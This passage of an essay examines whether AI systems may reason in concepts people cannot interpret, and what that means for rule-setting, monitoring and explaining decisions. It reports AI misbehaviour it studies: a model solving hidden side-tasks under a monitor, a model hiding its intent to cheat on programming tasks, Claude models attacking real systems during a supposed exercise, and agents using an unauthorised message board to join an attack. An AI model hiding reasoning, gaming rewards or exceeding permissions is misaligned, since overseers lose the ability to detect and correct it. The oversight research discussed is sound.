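If a model could write useful content in a form that people cannot interpret, it should be able to work on a second task while appearing to do only the first. OpenAI ran roughly this test on Astra, which had to solve a maths problem on the side without a monitor noticing. According to the system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra could solve the side problems, but the monitor, another model that looked for irrelevant maths in its reasoning and actions, caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that when a task is too hard for Astra to do without writing, it has to write the steps in a form the monitor can recognise.

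This is the most direct evidence against alien content in the written reasoning of a leading model, since Astra would have had to write text that other people cannot read in order to succeed. The evidence is limited, because mathematics is easy for a monitor to recognise and Astra had to devise its own code on the spot. *astra is hard to monitor* suggests that a model might learn a code if training rewarded it at every stage. A code that hid only algebra would also be a poor example of alien content, because anyone with the key could read it.

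Alex Mallen, a researcher quoted in the same essay, expects a more radical change. If companies keep increasing recurrence until models can reason privately for any length of time, Mallen thinks the models will learn to use concepts that people fundamentally do not understand, perhaps within months or years. This is possible, because the pressure to use words that people know would be much weaker in such a model than in o3, whose private vocabulary still consisted of English words, used in their English sense about a third of the time.

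But a system can have hidden reasoning without unfamiliar concepts, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues' network searched without writing anything, but it computed only which towns it could reach. AlphaZero used concepts that surprised grandmasters, who could study every move it made. To support Mallen's prediction, researchers would have to find a latent state that shows the three signs Pierucci and colleagues look for, and that people still could not explain after long study. They could try this now on small latent models, where every state is available to them. It is not yet clear that they will have larger latent models to test. For a report it published in May 2026, AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning.

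## What uninterpretable content would mean for overseeing AI

People who oversee an AI system have to give it rules, notice when it causes trouble, and explain its decisions to those affected. They can do this without sharing all its concepts, just as a farmer can manage a sheepdog without knowing how the dog thinks about sheep. How much they need to share depends on the task.

### Giving a system rules

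Cappelen and Dever use the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" as an example. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Nobody could give this law to an AI system that lacked the concepts of injury and harm. They conclude that we have to settle whether a system's content is alien before we can think about aligning its goals with ours.

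They also propose a repair, which is a form of bridging. Designers could look for a concept in the system that is suitably related to harm, though not identical to it. They could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means, and whether it plays a role similar to the one that the distinction between good and bad lives plays for us.

An AI's concept may match a human one closely enough for conversation but not closely enough for a rule. Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans for running a hospital, and 200 of them would harm somebody. The system's closest concept to harm covers 190 of those and no other plans, so a rule against it would leave 810 plans, ten of them harmful. If the system chose at random from those 810, it would pick a harmful plan about 1 per cent of the time. But if it looks for the cheapest plan, and harming people saves money, the ten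 harmful plans will be near the top of its list.

The First Law example is less worrying in one respect for language models, because they have learned from so much human writing that they can often predict which actions people would call harmful. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) say that a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical version of it. By that standard, a model could understand "harm" even if it planned using other concepts. Its designers would still have to make it apply our concept of harm when it chose what to do.

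### Watching for trouble

A monitor, whether a person or another model, usually looks for behaviour that people have already named, such as deception, flattery or seeking power. Pierucci and colleagues consider these categories indispensable but argue that they may miss what drives a system. For example, people might correctly call an action self-preserving even though the internal state behind it tracks some mixture of how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how much of the task remains. They would then misjudge when the system would next act that way.

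Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Several Claude models were told they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake let them reach other organisations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic revised its first account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues add that none of this shows Claude was using a concept people lack.

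A monitor that tracked only network traffic could have detected the attacks without any theory of what Claude believed. People can recognise damage however the system represents it. They need to know what drives the system mainly to predict damage that has not happened yet. Even one of the stable but uninterpretable internal states that Pierucci and colleagues want to look for could serve as an alarm for such damage, much like the doctors' red light. But people would have to learn from past cases what the alarm indicated, so it would be less useful for a kind of harm that had never occurred.

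### Explaining a decision

If a bank in the European Union (EU) turned Lucie down automatically, the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would give her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Cappelen and Dever point out that such information is hard to provide even for a system with human content, and harder if nobody knows what kind of content the system has.

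In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on a similar case. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used and how. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that describing every step would not be enough either. Lucie's bank, which let her watch the whole calculation, would therefore have failed to explain its decision.

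The Court suggested telling customers how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 600 and reruns SmartCredit on altered copies of Lucie's file.

| Change to Lucie's file | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 550 |
| Income 10 per cent higher | 556 |
| One missed payment removed | 571 |
| Two more years at her present address | 618 |

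Lucie now knows that two more years at her address would have got her the loan. If the bank has recorded the wrong moving date, she can challenge the decision even if neither she nor the bank knows what 13,483 means.

This explanation works because Lucie understands both the entries in her file and the decision. It would be less useful if the file contained thousands of location readings from her phone, none of which made much difference alone. It also doesn't explain why her address matters. If SmartCredit combines address history with other data into a factor that nobody can describe, the bank can list changes that would have helped her but may be unable to state the principle it applied. The press release mentions such changes as one way to make a decision intelligible, but doesn't settle whether they would be enough here.

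An explanation that people can follow also has to leave things out. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares explanations to maps, which would be useless if they were as detailed as the land itself. The paper concludes that people will only ever have partial interpretations of neural networks. These can still expose a serious mistake. In Demichelis's example, an image classifier confused wolves with snow because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A method that shows which parts of a picture affected the answer could reveal this without explaining the rest of the network.

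Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. People can ask for one if a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them, and whoever used the system has to answer, rather than the company that built it (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 86*). The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to credit assessment and other listed uses only from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not appear to affect it directly, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) also warn, in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should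 Reinforce Them*, that the right may be narrower than intended. Until these questions are settled, Lucie would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### The diamond in the vault

An explanation can satisfy Lucie without being true. Christiano and colleagues study this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system controls the locks and other machinery that protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best.

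Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. For example, a thief might replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would have to take the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information that the system has but the video does not show. They want to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

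People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
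|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | an empty stand | no | no | yes |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the camera | a hand, then a photograph | no | no | yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | the diamond | no | yes | no |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first three cases, so their scores give no reason to prefer either. Their answers differ only on the perfect fake, which people cannot label reliably. If people had mislabelled some of the training cases, the human simulator would score higher, because it would repeat their mistakes.

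Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the system's own best guess. If the system observes *o*, then *y* is an honest answer to a question about *Y* when

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible answer *y*′,

where the probabilities come from the system's model of the world. Suppose the evaluator who gives feedback is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe, if the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that gets the best possible score will copy them.

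The theorem shows that feedback from an evaluator who is right throughout training cannot guarantee an honest system, but not that a dishonest one is likely. Developers would need some other reason to expect honesty, such as evidence that translation is easier to learn than simulation.

### How mismatched concepts make honesty harder to learn

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer, because the system may have nothing that corresponds to the question.

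Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. A translator could go through the points and work out which of those places the diamond is in. If the predictor instead represents atoms, or the fields physicists use to describe particles, the translation could be much longer. The human simulator's task would stay about the same size, because it depends on how people interpret videos.

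One might therefore reward simplicity to favour the translator. This works if the human simulator takes a million instructions and the translator takes 10,000, but fails if the translator takes 5 million. Rewarding speed can fail similarly, because a larger predictor may also take longer to translate.

Another approach is to penalise reporters that need the predictor's finished video, because a translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that a thief takes the diamond. This penalty can miss a bad reporter if the thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the bad reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft happens.

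Christiano and colleagues also ask whether people could learn the predictor's concepts. AI assistants might teach them new science, but training could produce a method of predicting videos that is much easier to discover than to explain. Even if people adopted the predictor's whole model of the world, that model might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. They could then predict the video without knowing what to tell the diamond's owner.

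Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents can guarantee that the predictor's latent determines whether the diamond is in the room, but it does not help much here because it provides no way to extract the answer. Unfamiliar concepts could therefore cause trouble even for people who only want an honest answer to an ordinary question.

### Attempts to elicit latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is happening. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers based on irrelevant details.

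The center then looked for a way to avoid translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and finding out why the predictor expects to see it. The reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer applies, so an alarm could go off without anyone having to find the predictor's concept of a diamond. However, the alarm might also go off if a cleaner briefly took the diamond away to polish it. At the time, the center had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible.

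In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They could recover the word both by examining the model's activations and without looking inside the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that such techniques helped auditors discover what three families of models kept secret.

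In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of bad feedback by describing it to the model. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether users had solved simple addition problems correctly, but the training also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each problem came with a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The final test used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. The method failed in three of the nine training runs.

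These experiments all used content that people understand, such as a secret word or a sum. They test whether people can get information from a model that has an incentive to withhold it, but not what happens when the model's concepts differ from ours. Harris and colleagues' method even depends on the model and people sharing a concept of what counts as a reliable evaluator.

### What overseers can secure without shared concepts

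If translation fails, overseers have other options. None of them requires people to understand everything inside the system.

| Response | What it can secure | What it can miss or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning in readable text | Warning of plans that the model has to write down | Steps the model takes in its activations |
| Train for legibility | Answers that are easier to check | Some accuracy, and errors that sound convincing |
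| Check only the results | Correct results where there is a reliable test | Harm that the test does not detect |
| Use only what people can explain | Decisions that people can question | The benefits of methods nobody can explain |

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends that developers measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, and consider the result when deciding how to train and release the model. Readable reasoning is most useful if the model cannot do a difficult task without writing down the steps. The results from 2026 make it less certain that this is the case. If the model does have to write down the steps, the text must contain the information it needs for the task, but people could still misunderstand that text.

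Training can also make a model's answers easier to check, though this helps people less when the model has been trained to mislead them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school maths problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained it to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model, and trained the smaller model to catch them. People with limited time became better at checking the first model's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky version's. The more legible model also got fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness.

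Rewarding a chain of thought for looking harmless is riskier. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. The penalty, like the training in the SmartVault, depended on what an observer would conclude, so the model could avoid it by hiding the truth as well as by behaving honestly.

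Checking results works well when a test settles the question, as with proofs that a computer can check. Doctors could test the red light by treating people for whom it flashes and seeing whether they live longer. The SmartVault is different because the system can interfere with the camera that people use to check its work. People could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

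Overseers could also refuse to use any plan they do not understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but they expect strong incentives to use incomprehensible plans if those plans work much better. The consequences of refusing depend on the task. A bank that switched to a simpler scoring system might make less money, but doctors who ignored the red light until somebody could explain it might let patients die.

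### Whether alien content should be a priority

A sceptic could reply that overseers have more urgent problems. Most known failures involve content that people understand, such as flattery, cheating or a subject that a model leaves out of its reasoning. Pierucci and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a message board without permission, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could read the agents' reasoning but struggled to reconstruct what had happened because there was so much of it.

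Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to clear questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the SmartVault, which is all its owner wants to know. They argue that honest answers to such questions may be enough to deploy AI safely. If they are right, people could oversee a system without learning its strangest concepts, provided that it translated the relevant facts into concepts people understand.

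The sceptic's evidence has the same weakness as the finding that models mostly contain familiar concepts, because people describe failures using concepts they already have. If an unfamiliar concept had contributed to one of these incidents, investigators might still have attributed the incident to deception or poor reasoning. Repeated failures that no familiar cause could explain would strengthen the case for spending more on the problem.

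For now, most of the effort should go to problems with familiar content. Some of that work should also help with unfamiliar concepts, especially if researchers include cases where a system's concepts differ from ours in a known way. The Alignment Research Center suggests one that uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, covering 50 rows and columns in 200 steps. If one sensor detects something and a second sensor, 50 rows and columns away, detects something 200 steps later, they have usually detected the same glider, but they could have detected two gliders with the right timing. A network that predicts the sensors' readings might represent only cells, and researchers could test whether their methods can still use it to determine how many gliders there were.
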